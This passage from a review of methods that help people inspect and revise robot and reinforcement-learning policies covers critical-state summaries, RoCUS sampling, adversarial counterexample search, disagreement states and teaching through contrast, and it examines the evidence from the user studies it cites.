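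Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly. This group was less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, even though one of the policies failed in simple traffic. An informative selection of states can therefore also make people trust a policy more than they should.

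An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 72 participants, used Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand and planted at most one error in each. Participants' trust fell sharply when a set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, but their ratings hardly changed when a set left out a state that should have been critical. That omission made them slightly more inclined to take control, though the difference could have been chance.

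This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to revise a specification, because the person can discover something they forgot to specify only by noticing that it is missing. For the robot arm with the cup, $R_1$ subtracts 1 for every step. If the arm moves from cell to cell on a grid, a step in the wrong direction makes the journey two steps longer wherever the arm is, so every state away from the edges has the same importance under Amir and Amir's formula, whether the cup is above the laptop or bare table. The laptop stands out only under $R_3$, after the person has added it to the reward. A careful person might notice that no critical state involves the laptop, but the Pong participants were poor at noticing such omissions.

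### Sampling situations that produce a stated behaviour

A person may instead be able to name a behaviour they want to see, such as jerky movement, a near miss or an unusually long route. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) looks for situations that are both likely to occur and likely to bring out that behaviour. Zhou, Booth and colleagues argue that simulating many situations and keeping the most extreme runs can mislead. Suppose a self-driving car swerves most violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. If the car will only ever drive in New York City, its developers would learn more from a milder swerve to avoid a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

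Let $e$ be an environment, for example an arrangement of obstacles, and let $p(e)$ be the probability of meeting it in use. Running the robot there produces a run $\tau$, and a behaviour measure $b(\tau,e)$ gives that run a number, such as its length. For a target value $b^*$, RoCUS draws samples from

$$p(e,\tau \mid \hat b = b^*) \;\propto\; \mathcal{N}\big(b^*;\, b(\tau,e),\, \sigma^2\big)\; p(\tau \mid e)\; p(e).$$

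This is Bayes' rule. The first factor is larger for runs whose behaviour is near the target, the middle one for runs that are likely in their environment, and the last for environments that are common. The measured value $b$ rarely equals $b^*$ exactly, so the formula uses a noisy version, $\hat b$, which is normally distributed around $b$. The width $\sigma$ determines how close $b$ must be to $b^*$. If the person wants the largest possible value instead of a particular one, RoCUS maps the measure into the range from 0 to 1 and sets the target to 1.

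The person chooses a fraction $\alpha$ of ordinary runs that should count as close to the target, and the program works out $\sigma$ from that. Choosing $\sigma$ directly would be awkward because it depends on the units of the measure. Lowering $\alpha$ gives examples that are more striking and less like everyday behaviour.

The program usually cannot draw from this distribution directly, so it uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The steps below apply to a robot that always behaves the same way in the same environment.

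1. Pick a random environment, run the robot in it and compute the right-hand side of the formula as a score.
2. Change the environment slightly, for example by moving an obstacle, and compute the new score.
3. If the new score is higher, move to the new environment. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. (The ratio needs a correction if the change is more likely in one direction than in the other.)
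4. Record the current environment, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

After enough repetitions, environments appear in the record at about the frequencies given by the formula. Zhou and colleagues collected 10,000 samples per question and discarded the first 5,000, which still depended on the starting point. This took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with a graphics card.

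P23's agent is a small enough example to work out by hand. Let the measure be the share of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and let the target be 0. Suppose the agent scores 0.5 in the eight placements with adjacent corners and 0 in the four with opposite corners. With $\sigma = 0.25$, each adjacent placement gets a weight of $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and each opposite one a weight of 1. Sampling by these weights raises the chance of seeing opposite corners from 33% to $4/(4 + 8 \times 0.135) \approx 79\%$. A sampler is unnecessary for 12 placements, but the same calculation applies when obstacles can be anywhere.

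In their robot example, Zhou and colleagues simulated an arm with seven joints that had to reach under a T-shaped divider on a table. One controller pulled the gripper towards the target and bent its path around obstacles. The gripper always succeeded when simulated alone, but with the whole arm attached it succeeded less than 15% of the time. Because failures were so common, the researchers sampled successes, looking for targets that the gripper got as close to as possible. All of these were on the left. On the right, the forearm or elbow was more likely to catch on the divider, even when the gripper kept clear. The researchers widened the safety margins around the divider from 10 and 7 cm to 20 cm. Successful targets then appeared on both sides, and they report a drastic improvement but don't give a new success rate.

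This example tests inspection followed by a repair, but the researchers changed the settings of a hand-designed controller rather than the specification of a learned policy. They also did the debugging themselves, so the example does not show that other people would spot the same pattern or know what to do about it.

RoCUS grew out of *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a method that samples images for which a classifier has a chosen level of confidence. For one picture that contained only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. Removing a small red cylinder lowered that confidence to 0.1%. Booth, Zhou and colleagues also used the method to look for handwritten digits on which a classifier was evenly split between two answers. It produced such cases for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, while a standard set of 10,000 test images contained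 them for 10.

However, the 38 pairs came from an image generator that tends to make blurry digits. With a generator that made sharper ones, the sampler rarely found an undecided case. To check whether the sampler was at fault, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to be undecided, and the sampler found undecided cases every time. They concluded that the original classifier is rarely undecided about realistic digits. Similarly, if $p(e)$ includes situations that a robot will never meet, the sampler may fill the selection with faults that do not matter in practice.

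### Searching for violations of a safety rule

If the person can write down exactly what must never happen, a program can search directly for cases where it does. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta used this approach on four simulated control tasks in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (NeurIPS 2021). The search is adversarial in that the program looks for situations that make the policy fail, without considering how likely they are.

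The first step is to turn the safety rule into a number that falls below zero when the robot breaks the rule. In the lunar lander example, the craft must not tilt below −0.5 when it is less than 5 metres from the ground. It breaks this rule when both $\mu_1 = \text{height} - 5$ and $\mu_2 = \text{angle} + 0.5$ are negative. The search then looks for starting conditions that make the number for the whole rule as low as possible.

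Each test requires a complete simulated run, so the program has to choose its tests economically. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every untested condition $p$, the model gives a predicted result and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. The program then runs the test with the greatest expected improvement,

$$EI(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ f^* - f(p))\big],$$

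where $f^*$ is the lowest value found so far and $f(p)$ is the unknown result of the new test. A condition can score well because the model predicts a low value or because the model is very uncertain about it. After each failure, the program removes the surrounding region from the search, so that it looks for different failures instead of finding the same one again.

The method found an average of 174 failures per 200-test search for a cart balancing a pole, 80 for a pendulum, and about 41 each for a two-legged walker and the lander. All four policies had already finished training and earned high rewards. Some lander runs that broke the rules earned more than 200 points because the craft touched down smoothly in the wrong place. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta give no count of failures from 200 random tests, so it is hard to say how much the optimisation helped.

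They then repaired the policies without involving a person. They trained a second policy to act correctly just before each failure and adjusted the original policy towards it. This took between 20,000 and 80,000 extra training steps, whereas retraining from scratch with the failures included took at least a million. They report that no failures remained in any task, but their results table lists 89 for the pendulum.

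The repair makes the policy follow the safety rule but leaves the reward function unchanged. If the reward function caused the failures, they can return when someone trains another policy on it. In the loop, the person would see the failures and decide whether to change the reward function, the training conditions or the rule.

The rule itself may well need changing, since a formal property is also a specification, and people make mistakes when writing one. In the lander example, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta add $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and treat a negative sum as a violation. At a height of 1 metre and an angle of −0.3, the sum is $-4 + 0.2 = -3.8$, yet the craft is not tilted too far. Taking the larger of the two quantities instead of their sum would remove the problem, but rescaling them, as they suggest, does not. The printed rule for the lander in their experiments requires an angle above −1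 *or* below 1, which every number satisfies. They presumably meant "and", and the slip may be only in the printed version. A search that used the rule as printed could never find a violation, so the policy would look safe.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge further limits of their method. The number that the search minimises has to change smoothly as the run changes, and the method can't handle rules about the order of events, such as "stop before turning". Failing to find a counterexample also doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe.

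### Comparing the policy before and after a revision

After a revision, the person mainly wants to know what has changed. Separate summaries of the old and new behaviour are a poor way to find out. Amitai and Amir (2022) point out in *I Don't Think So* that two capable agents may have the same important states and act the same way in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries would then look alike even if the agents behaved differently elsewhere. If the summaries differ, they show the agents in different situations, so the viewer still can't tell what one agent would have done in the other's situation.

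Amitai and Amir therefore look for disagreement states, in which two policies choose different actions. One policy, the leader, controls the simulation while the program checks at each step which action the other would choose. When the actions differ, the program lets the other policy take over for 5 or 10 steps, depending on the task, and records where it ends up. It then resets the simulation to the point of disagreement and lets the leader continue. Afterwards the policies swap roles, because the leader determines which situations arise. The viewer sees both continuations on the same screen.

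In two user studies, Amitai and Amir compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS. Their agents played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river, or drove on a simulated motorway. Participants identified the better agent significantly more often with disagreement summaries, and did at least as well at recognising how the agents' behaviour differed. Both agents were finished, and neither was a revised version of the other, so the use described here extends their method.

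A revised policy usually behaves like the old one in most situations, and a person who inspects only the states where the two disagree can skip all of these. When the person with the cup replaces $R_2$ with $R_3$, the old policy turns aside at the edge of the table and the new one carries on. The program would find this disagreement in the first run. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure to collect disagreements and the states that each policy reaches from them.

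The ranking of disagreements would need to change, however. There may be thousands of them, and Amitai and Amir's summaries have room for five. They rescale each agent's values to run from 0 to 1, add the two agents' values for a state to get $V(s)$, and rank a disagreement by

$$\big|V(\text{leader's last state}) - V(\text{other's last state})\big|.$$

The score is high when one outcome is good and the other bad by both agents' values. This helps to identify the more skilful of two agents with the same goal, but a revision changes the goal. Suppose the old policy ends in a state worth 0.9 by the old values and 0.1 by the new ones, and the revised policy ends in a state with these values reversed. Both sums are 1, so the disagreement scores 0 and the summary omits it, even though the revision has reversed the robot's priorities at that point. Taking the difference under each set of values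 and then adding the two differences would give 1.6 out of a possible 2. Amitai and Amir describe other rankings, but they used this one in their studies.

Some disagreements will also come from chance in training rather than from the revision, since two policies trained on the same reward can differ. A person could estimate how many by training two policies on the old reward and counting their disagreements. If the robot's movements are continuous, two policies will hardly ever choose exactly the same action, so the program would need a threshold for how far apart two actions must be to count as a disagreement.

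Zhou and colleagues suggest another way to compare controllers as future work. The behaviour measure in RoCUS could take one run from each controller in the same environment and return the difference between the runs. A developer could then look for road conditions in which a new version of a car swerves more than the old one. This suits a person who already has a particular side effect in mind, while disagreement states can also reveal changes the person did not expect.

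### What the methods need and what they miss

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states and HIGHLIGHTS | Action values or action probabilities, and recorded runs | Anything that the reward leaves out |
| Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS | A way to run the system, a realistic distribution of situations and a behaviour measure | Behaviour that nobody measured |
| Adversarial search | A simulator, a range of conditions and a formal safety property | Violations of rules that nobody wrote down, and how likely a failure is |
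| Disagreement states | Two policies, a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and action values for the ranking | Faults that both policies share |

None of the methods considers what the person already believes, so a summary may consist of things they know.

The requirements matter for robot policies that are built on large vision-language models and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train these policies to imitate demonstrations, so there is often no reward function and no action values for identifying critical states. Some policies give probabilities for their actions, but low entropy may only mean that the demonstrators all did the same thing, whether or not the choice of action mattered.

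Sampling and adversarial search are easier to transfer, since they only require running the policy and measuring the result. Zhou and colleagues applied RoCUS to a small controller that had learned by imitation. A large model would require much more computation. If a simulated run took 30 seconds, 10,000 samples would take about 83 hours on one simulator, although several samplers can work in parallel. The search would also have to vary the scene's appearance and the instruction's wording. There is no obvious way to change a sentence slightly, as one can with an obstacle's position, and Booth and colleagues limit Bayes-TrEx to situations that a fairly small set of numbers can describe.

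The most important failures these methods can miss are the ones nobody thought to measure. Every method in the table depends on a reward, behaviour measure or safety rule that a person wrote earlier, and the person may have forgotten the same thing each time. Someone who left the laptop out of $R_1$ would probably not think to measure the cup's distance from the laptop. Disagreement states depend least on what the person wrote, but they cannot help in the first round, when there is no earlier policy to compare. Booth and colleagues warn that people may trust a system too much if a search reveals nothing bad.

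Inspecting the results of a search for one behaviour can reveal others. Zhou and colleagues searched for runs in which their imitation-trained controller kept close to a straight line. The samples showed that it mostly passed obstacles on the left and very close to them, though they had not set out to measure either behaviour. They attributed passing on the left to chance in the data or training. The controller passed close to obstacles because they had smoothed the demonstrations until the paths ran right beside them.

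Random runs are still worth inspecting. They are inefficient for finding rare failures, but they can reveal a common fault that no measure covers. The raters noticed simulated humanoids hopping backwards just by watching recordings. A search guided by the benchmark's reward would have missed those policies because they scored well. A person with time to watch ten clips might reasonably pick two or three at random.

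## What counts as a counterexample, and why contrast helps

A counterexample can be either an environment where the robot does not behave as intended or an alternative policy shown beside the robot's own. In research on helping people predict what robots will do, it can also be the path a person wrongly expects the robot to take.

### Three meanings in one muddy yard

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that can illustrate all three. Each step reduces the robot's reward by 1, and crossing mud reduces it by a further 3. In one yard, a single patch of mud lies on the direct path and the detour adds two steps, so the robot goes round. In another yard, two patches form a wider barrier and the detour adds four steps, so the robot drives through the mud.

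Suppose the robot's owner wants it to stay out of mud whenever there is a dry way round. The yard with two patches is then a counterexample environment. Comparing the penalties for the two routes shows whether the problem is in the specification or the training. Driving through adds 3 and the detour would add 4, so the robot did what the specification rewards, and the specification does not match the owner's intent. If the robot had driven through the single patch, where the detour adds only 2, it would not have been following the specification, and the owner should suspect the training. An owner who was happy to trade some mud for a shorter trip would not consider either yard a counterexample.

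A counterexample policy needs a second robot, such as one with a penalty of 5 for mud. In the yard with two patches, this robot takes the detour. The owner can see from the two robots' paths that the choice depends on the mud penalty, which helps close the gap between the conceptual model and the policy. The comparison also suggests a revision, but an incomplete one, because a robot with a penalty of 5 would still drive through a mud barrier if avoiding it took six extra steps.

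The third meaning depends on what the person already believes. Someone who has seen only the yard with one patch knows that the robot avoids mud but not how strongly, so they may well expect a detour in the other yard too. The robot's direct path then surprises them and corrects that belief. A careful observer can work out from the first yard that the penalty for mud is at least 2, and from the second that it is at most 4. Lee and colleagues use the path the person expects to decide which yard to show next, but they do not show the person that mistaken path.

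In this case, the person expects the same detour that the second robot takes. The two paths differ if the person believes something else. Someone who thinks the robot ignores mud expects it to drive through the two patches, so the detour there doesn't correct any mistake of theirs. They would learn more from watching the robot go round the single patch.

| Meaning | What is needed to find one | Gap it helps to close |
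|---|---|---|
| Situation where the robot violates intent | The person's judgement, or a rule that stands in for it | Specification against intent, or policy against specification |
| Alternative policy | A second policy to run in the same situation | Conceptual model against policy |
| Path the person expects | An estimate of what the person believes | Conceptual model against policy |

### Two theories of how people learn from comparison

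The 2022 review by Booth and colleagues uses two theories to explain why seeing what a robot does not do might help. In the Variation Theory of Learning, the education researcher Ference Marton holds that people have to notice the critical aspects of what they are learning. An aspect is something that can vary, such as colour, and it is critical if nobody can understand the concept without it. The theory prescribes four steps for each aspect a teacher wants to bring out.

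| Step | What varies | With the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The robot crosses the same yard several times |
| Contrast | Only the chosen aspect | In that yard, the person sees its path beside that of a robot that pays 5 for mud |
| Generalisation | Everything except the chosen aspect | The original robot crosses yards with other shapes and other patches of mud |
| Fusion | Everything | Both robots cross many different yards |

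Contrast comes before generalisation because people have trouble noticing something that never changes. Someone who watches one robot in 20 different yards sees 20 layouts but only one penalty for crossing mud, and may attribute the robot's choices to the layouts. In an earlier workshop paper, *How to Understand Your Robot*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues accept that teachers often ignore this order and that people still learn. They add that a person who can already pick out the aspect being taught can often go straight to generalisation. Their example is someone who knows that a robot arm turns its shoulder joints before its wrist and only needs to see it reach for new targets.

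Analogical Transfer Theory describes how people use something familiar (the base) to understand something unfamiliar (the target). If a delivery robot looks like a car, people will expect it to move like one, but they will be wrong if its wheels let it slide sideways. A good comparison depends on structural alignment, the matching of corresponding parts of two things. Once the parts are matched, the differences between the two things stand out, which the theory calls difference detection.

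For a robot, alignment means showing two paths with the same start and goal, side by side or drawn over each other. Booth and colleagues found this alignment missing in two well-known studies that asked people which of two clips they preferred, because the clips began and ended in different places. In another study, Jain and colleagues had participants watch paths one after another and rank them from memory, which they listed as a limitation of their work.

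### The review of 35 works

Booth and colleagues used these theories to assess 35 works on people teaching and learning about robots. Some summarised a policy or tried to correct a person's beliefs. In the others, people taught robots through feedback, preferences or corrections. All 35 used some principle from the theories without citing them, but none followed the sequence of repetition, contrast, generalisation and fusion. The workshop paper reports the same result for an earlier set of 40 works.

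Studies of feedback were often furthest from the sequence. In several, both the policy and the situations changed while the person was still judging the policy, so people began with fusion. Preference studies came closer because they have to show alternatives. In a study of physical corrections, Bajcsy and colleagues compared a robot that updated every feature of its objective after a push with one that updated only the feature the push had changed most. Updating one feature at a time worked better, which is somewhat encouraging, but they measured the robot's learning rather than the person's.

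The review shows that the sequence was untested in robotics, but not that it works, because none of the 35 studies compared one order with another. Applying the labels also takes judgement. Booth and colleagues describe RoCUS as contrast because it varies the environment under a fixed policy. They describe a 2019 method by Huang and colleagues as generalisation, although it does the same, because they took a different aspect to be the focus.

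### A test with a robot arm

In 2023, Horter, Glassman and colleagues tested whether adding contrast helps people predict a robot's movements, in *Varying How We Teach*. Dragan and Srinivasa had found in 2014 that familiarisation, or watching a robot make many movements, helps people predict its motion, but less so when the motion is less humanlike. Horter and colleagues therefore chose a motion that people find hard to predict.

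Three motion planners generated movements for a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. One produced natural-looking movement. The other two moved the arm to the same final position one joint at a time, one working from wrist to shoulder and the other from shoulder to wrist. Participants had to learn to recognise the wrist-first motion.

The online study had three groups. One group (18 people) had no teaching. The familiarisation group (19 people) watched 14 videos of the wrist-first motion, each with a different target. The contrast group (21 people) watched 14 videos in seven pairs. Each pair showed the wrist-first and shoulder-first motions side by side for a different target, with a label on the correct one. Everyone then took the same six-question test. For each question, they watched three videos with the same start and end, one from each planner, and chose which they thought was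 the robot's. For the two groups with teaching, two questions used a start and end they had already seen, two had a new start and two had a new end.

| Group | All questions | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 2.0% | – | – |
| Familiarisation | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Contrast | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

People without teaching scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, because 89.9% of their answers picked the natural motion. The advantage of contrast over familiarisation was statistically significant in new settings (p = 0.01) but not overall (p = 0.08). Horter and colleagues had predicted the advantage in new settings, since Variation Theory is supposed to help people apply what they learn elsewhere. The contrast group also saw only half as many examples of the correct motion.

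Horter and colleagues call the study preliminary, and its statistics deserve some caution. The p-values match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.16 and 0.02. The test for new settings also appears to treat each person's two scores as if they came from different people. If everyone's two scores were identical, the two-sided p-value would be roughly 0.1. The percentages fit whole numbers of answers only if the familiarisation group had 21 people and the contrast group 19, so the paper may have swapped the two sizes, which would not change the comparison.

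A bigger problem is that the contrast group had already watched one of the test's two wrong answers, the shoulder-first motion, seven times as the incorrect motion, while the familiarisation group had never seen it. The familiarisation group scored exactly 50% in new settings, as we would expect if people ruled out the natural motion and guessed between the other two. This is only a possibility, because Horter and colleagues do not say which wrong videos people chose. A test with an unfamiliar wrong motion, such as one that starts with the elbow, would show whether the contrast group understood the wrist-first rule or had just learned to reject shoulder-first videos.

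The study tests only the conceptual model. The arm used planners rather than a learned policy, it did not estimate what people believed, and nobody revised a specification.

### Teaching with paths that people wrongly expect

In Horter and colleagues' study, every participant in the contrast group saw the same alternative, whatever they believed. Lee and colleagues instead tried to anticipate what people might believe. They assumed that people work out a robot's reward from its behaviour, sampled rewards that a person might have in mind, and computed the path that each reward would produce. They then picked the demonstration that would rule out the most mistaken beliefs. The method they compared theirs with considered only paths that differ from the robot's by one action and then return to its policy. A person is unlikely to think of many of these, such as a path that avoids one patch of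 mud and then drives through the next.

The study had 216 participants, who watched demonstrations in three simple simulated tasks and predicted the robot's path in new situations. Overall, the two ways of choosing demonstrations did equally well. With demonstrations based on expected paths, people got 44% of the hard questions and 83% of the easy ones right, compared with 37% and 90% with the other method. They also reported more mental effort. The lower score on easy questions came from participants who had to learn about all the task's features at once. They scored 75%, while those who learned about the features gradually scored 91%.

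Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have been too surprising to understand. Their study tested the conceptual model together with a simple learner model. The learner model assumed that everyone held the same beliefs, and it did not adjust to participants' answers.

In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) went further and showed people the wrong path. The idea comes from mathematics teaching, where students often remember more if they have to explain and correct a wrong solution. Narayan took the wrong paths from an earlier study by Lee and colleagues that used the same lessons. If most people who got a practice question wrong had drawn the same path, Narayan used that path. Otherwise, Narayan looked for a mistaken belief that could explain most of the wrong answers and used a common path that followed from it. One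 such belief was that crossing mud was penalised less than taking two steps, which led people to cut through mud that the robot would avoid.

The 39 participants learned about two simulated robots, a taxi and one that could pick up a skateboard. They all saw the same demonstrations, and only their practice questions differed.

| Group | Task in each practice question | First test | Test 24 to 36 hours later |
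|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Predict the robot's path | 14 people | 12 people |
| Self-explanation | Predict the path and explain why | 13 people | 8 people |
| Erroneous examples | Explain what is wrong with a path, then correct it and explain the correction | 12 people | 10 people |

On the first test, the groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly (p = 0.53) or in how much reward their wrong paths would have lost (p = 0.70). The same was true a day later. To measure retention, Narayan compared each group's results on the two tests. The control group gave fewer correct answers on the second test and the other two groups gave more, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.59). The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses.

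The abstract nevertheless says that the findings suggest better retention. That idea is reasonable to test in a larger study, but this one provides little evidence for it. The self-explanation group's losses also fell the most between the tests, so if anything helped, it may have been the explaining rather than the wrong paths. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

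The design also makes the effect of counterexamples hard to detect, because everyone, including the control group, saw their own path beside the correct one whenever they answered a practice question wrongly. This is probably the most relevant contrast available to a person with a mistaken belief.

Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, as Lee and colleagues assume people do. These 15 generally predicted the robot's behaviour better than the others. The thesis's data cannot show whether this way of thinking improved their predictions or whether stronger participants preferred it.

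### Where alternative policies come from

Past mistakes are available only after many people have attempted the same task. To show an alternative policy, a robot usually has to get it from another planner, a changed reward or an earlier version of itself.

Another planner provides a good contrast if it differs in only one respect. Horter and colleagues' two joint-by-joint planners differ only in the order in which they move the joints, so a viewer who sees a difference knows what caused it. The natural planner would have made a poorer contrast with the wrist-first motion because it moves the joints together and the whole path changes.

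Changing one weight in the reward gives more control, but it helps only in situations where the change affects what the robot does. The table shows what delivery robots with three different penalties for mud would do in the two yards.

| Extra cost of crossing mud | One patch (2 extra steps to go round) | Two patches (4 extra steps to go round) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through | Through |
| 3 (the actual robot) | Round | Through |
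| 5 | Round | Round |

The robot with a low mud penalty provides a useful contrast only in the first yard, and the robot with a high mud penalty only in the second. A program would therefore have to choose the penalty weight and the situation together.

Computing a path for each new weight takes very little time in a small grid. A learned policy needs another training run for each weight, and the training itself can fail, as it did with some rewards in Hungry Thirsty. If the alternative robot has trained badly, the person may blame the changed weight for behaviour caused by the poor training.

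Using an earlier version of the robot for contrast requires no extra work, because the previous round has already produced it. The person may also half remember how that version behaved and still expect it. A search for disagreement states can supply the pairs of paths, although some pairs will be useless, as in Amitai and Amir's example of two cars that pass a slower vehicle on different sides and end up in the same place. Comparison with an earlier version isolates a single aspect only if the person made a single change.

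The best alternative may also change during a lesson. Before any teaching, nearly everyone in Horter and colleagues' study expected the natural motion, so that was the mistake to correct. After a few examples of the robot turning one joint at a time, the order of the joints was probably harder to learn, which would make the shoulder-first motion the better contrast.

### From the classroom to the robot

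The case for using counterexample policies in the loop can be set out as four claims.

1. Students learn a concept better when they compare aligned examples that vary in a planned way.
2. A robot's policy can be learned like a classroom concept, by noticing a few critical aspects.
3. People who see planned variation therefore predict the robot better.
4. People who predict the robot better write better specifications for it.

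The first claim has the most support. Booth and colleagues cite experiments in which mathematics students learned more from comparing solutions side by side than from studying them one after another. In other experiments they cite, novice negotiators who compared two cases applied the lesson to new cases better than those who studied the cases separately. Asking the novices to describe what the cases had in common helped most. These experiments support comparison and variation in general, but they do not establish that all four steps are necessary or that their order matters.

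The analogy between a policy and a classroom concept is weaker, because a teacher knows the concept and can choose which aspect to vary, whereas someone working with a robot has to choose before anyone knows what is wrong. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not determine which aspect to vary and that designers will need to experiment a lot.

A poor choice of what to vary can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the arm with the cup avoids the whole table, and a designer compares its behaviour under penalties of 1 and 5. With a penalty of 1, the arm passes over the laptop, and with a penalty of 5, it goes round the table. Both demonstrations are accurate, but together they support the wrong idea that a value in between would work. To remove the laptop instead, the designer would first have to suspect that the robot was counting the table as an object.

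The evidence on whether contrast improves prediction is mixed. Horter and colleagues found that it helped in new settings, while Lee and colleagues found that it helped on hard questions but hurt on easy ones. Booth and Glassman, who proposed applying Variation Theory to robots, also worked on the Horter study, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

People may also remember the wrong example as the robot's own behaviour. Horter and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson. Anyone who had mixed up the labels would have chosen the shoulder-first video, but the results do not separate those errors from others. In Narayan's study, the group shown erroneous examples did not get worse after a day, which is mildly reassuring, though only ten people took the second test. Showing the correct behaviour several times first, as the repetition step requires, seems a sensible precaution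 because first impressions of a robot tend to persist.

Better prediction does not guarantee better specification, as the first round with the cup illustrates.

Some evidence from outside robotics suggests that counterexamples can help people express what they want. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) describes Mocha, a tool for teaching a program to label text. The program learns simple pattern rules from sentences a person has labelled. A language model then writes similar sentences that still fit a rule but probably deserve a different label, and the tool shows the unchanged words in grey so that the differences stand out. Gebreegziabher and colleagues compare this to hearing someone define a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat between them, then asking that person whether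 grilled cheese counts.

In a study with 18 participants, Gebreegziabher and colleagues report that the tool made labelling more efficient and helped the program learn what users intended. Participants also said they understood the program and the data better. The study covers inspection and something close to revision, since participants could refine their definitions as they worked.

Labelling, however, is easier than writing a reward. A person who decides that grilled cheese is a sandwich can say so, and the program works out the new rule, but the delivery robot's owner has to find the rule themselves. They may understand why the robot drove through the mud, raise the penalty for mud from 3 to 5, and see the same behaviour again at a wider puddle.

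## How the robot models what the person has understood

Showing the delivery robot's owner its route through a yard with two patches of mud corrects the owner's belief only if they expected a detour there. To pick a useful yard to show, the robot needs a learner model, which is its estimate of what the owner currently believes. Most learner models assume that someone watching a robot infers the reward that would explain its behaviour.

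### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers call this reasoning inverse reinforcement learning. Usually a robot does it while watching a person. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, reversed the roles. In their setup, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the person knows the features but not the robot's true weights, $\theta^*$. The person starts with a prior belief $P(\theta)$ and updates it after watching the robot's best paths $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ in $n$ environments:

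$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta).$$

Here $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is how likely the person would find path $\xi_i$ if the robot had weights $\theta$. The robot looks for the environments $E_1, \dots, E_n$ that leave the person with the strongest belief in the true weights:

$$\arg\max_{E_1, \dots, E_n} P(\theta^* \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n).$$

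In practice, the program adds one environment at a time, always choosing the one that raises this probability most. It stops after ten, or earlier if adding another would not raise the probability.

The two yards show how the rule works. The delivery robot incurs a penalty of 1 for each action and a further 3 for crossing mud. Suppose the learner model gives a 60% chance that the owner thinks the mud penalty is 1, and 20% each to 3 and 5. In the first yard, the robot takes two extra actions to avoid the mud. An owner who believed the mud penalty was 1 would have predicted the straight path, so the detour rules out that belief and raises the probability that the owner believes the true value from 20% to 50%. In the second yard, the robot crosses the mud because avoiding it would take four extra actions. This rules out only the belief that the mud penalty is 5, so the probability of the true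 belief rises to just 25%. The robot should therefore show the first yard first. If the owner probably overestimated the mud penalty, it should start with the second.

This calculation treats the owner as a perfect reasoner, who discards every reward for which the observed path is not exactly the best one. Huang and colleagues doubted that people can do this, and compared it with more forgiving models. Let $d$ be the distance between the path a person saw and the path that weights $\theta$ would have produced. In one version, the person keeps $\theta$ as long as $d$ is below a threshold. In another, $\theta$ becomes less likely as the distance grows:

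$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \;\propto\; e^{-\lambda d}.$$

They measured $d$ by the difference in reward, by the physical distance between the paths, or by whether the paths followed the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car.

The study's participants watched a simulated self-driving car on a motorway, then tried to pick out its driving style from four possible paths in each of six new situations. After an attention check, 161 people remained. The program that assumed perfect reasoning showed a single example, because one was enough in theory to identify the weights. The best of the five models that allowed for imperfect reasoning, which used physical distance with a threshold, led to better scores (p = 0.025). This p-value is too favourable because the researchers selected and tested the model on the same participants. Its examples did not lead to significantly better scores than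 examples from random situations (p = 0.23).

The errors suggested a reason. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They did worse on merging behind than people who had seen neither. When the program also made sure that every strategy appeared at least once, participants did significantly better than with random examples (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy did not produce a significant improvement. The study tested the conceptual model and the selection of examples. The learner model was the same for everyone and did not adapt to a participant's performance, and nobody revised a specification.

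### People who copy instead of inferring

A person who expects the car to repeat whatever it did last time seems to be copying its behaviour more than inferring its reward. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They wrote one program that chose examples for a viewer who infers the agent's rewards, and another for a viewer who imitates, predicting that the agent will do what it did in the most similar situation the viewer has seen.

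In simulation, predictions were much less accurate when the examples had been chosen for the wrong kind of viewer. On a grid of coloured tiles, where the agent's reward depended only on colour, a simulated inferrer predicted every test action correctly after seeing examples meant for inferrers, but only 22% of them after seeing examples meant for imitators. Lage and colleagues then showed the examples to 147 people, who predicted nine actions and described how they had done it. Some saw the coloured grid, and the others saw an agent that used six blood measurements to choose drugs for simulated HIV patients, with the names disguised.

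| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring a reward | One person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples for imitators | 45% | 38% |
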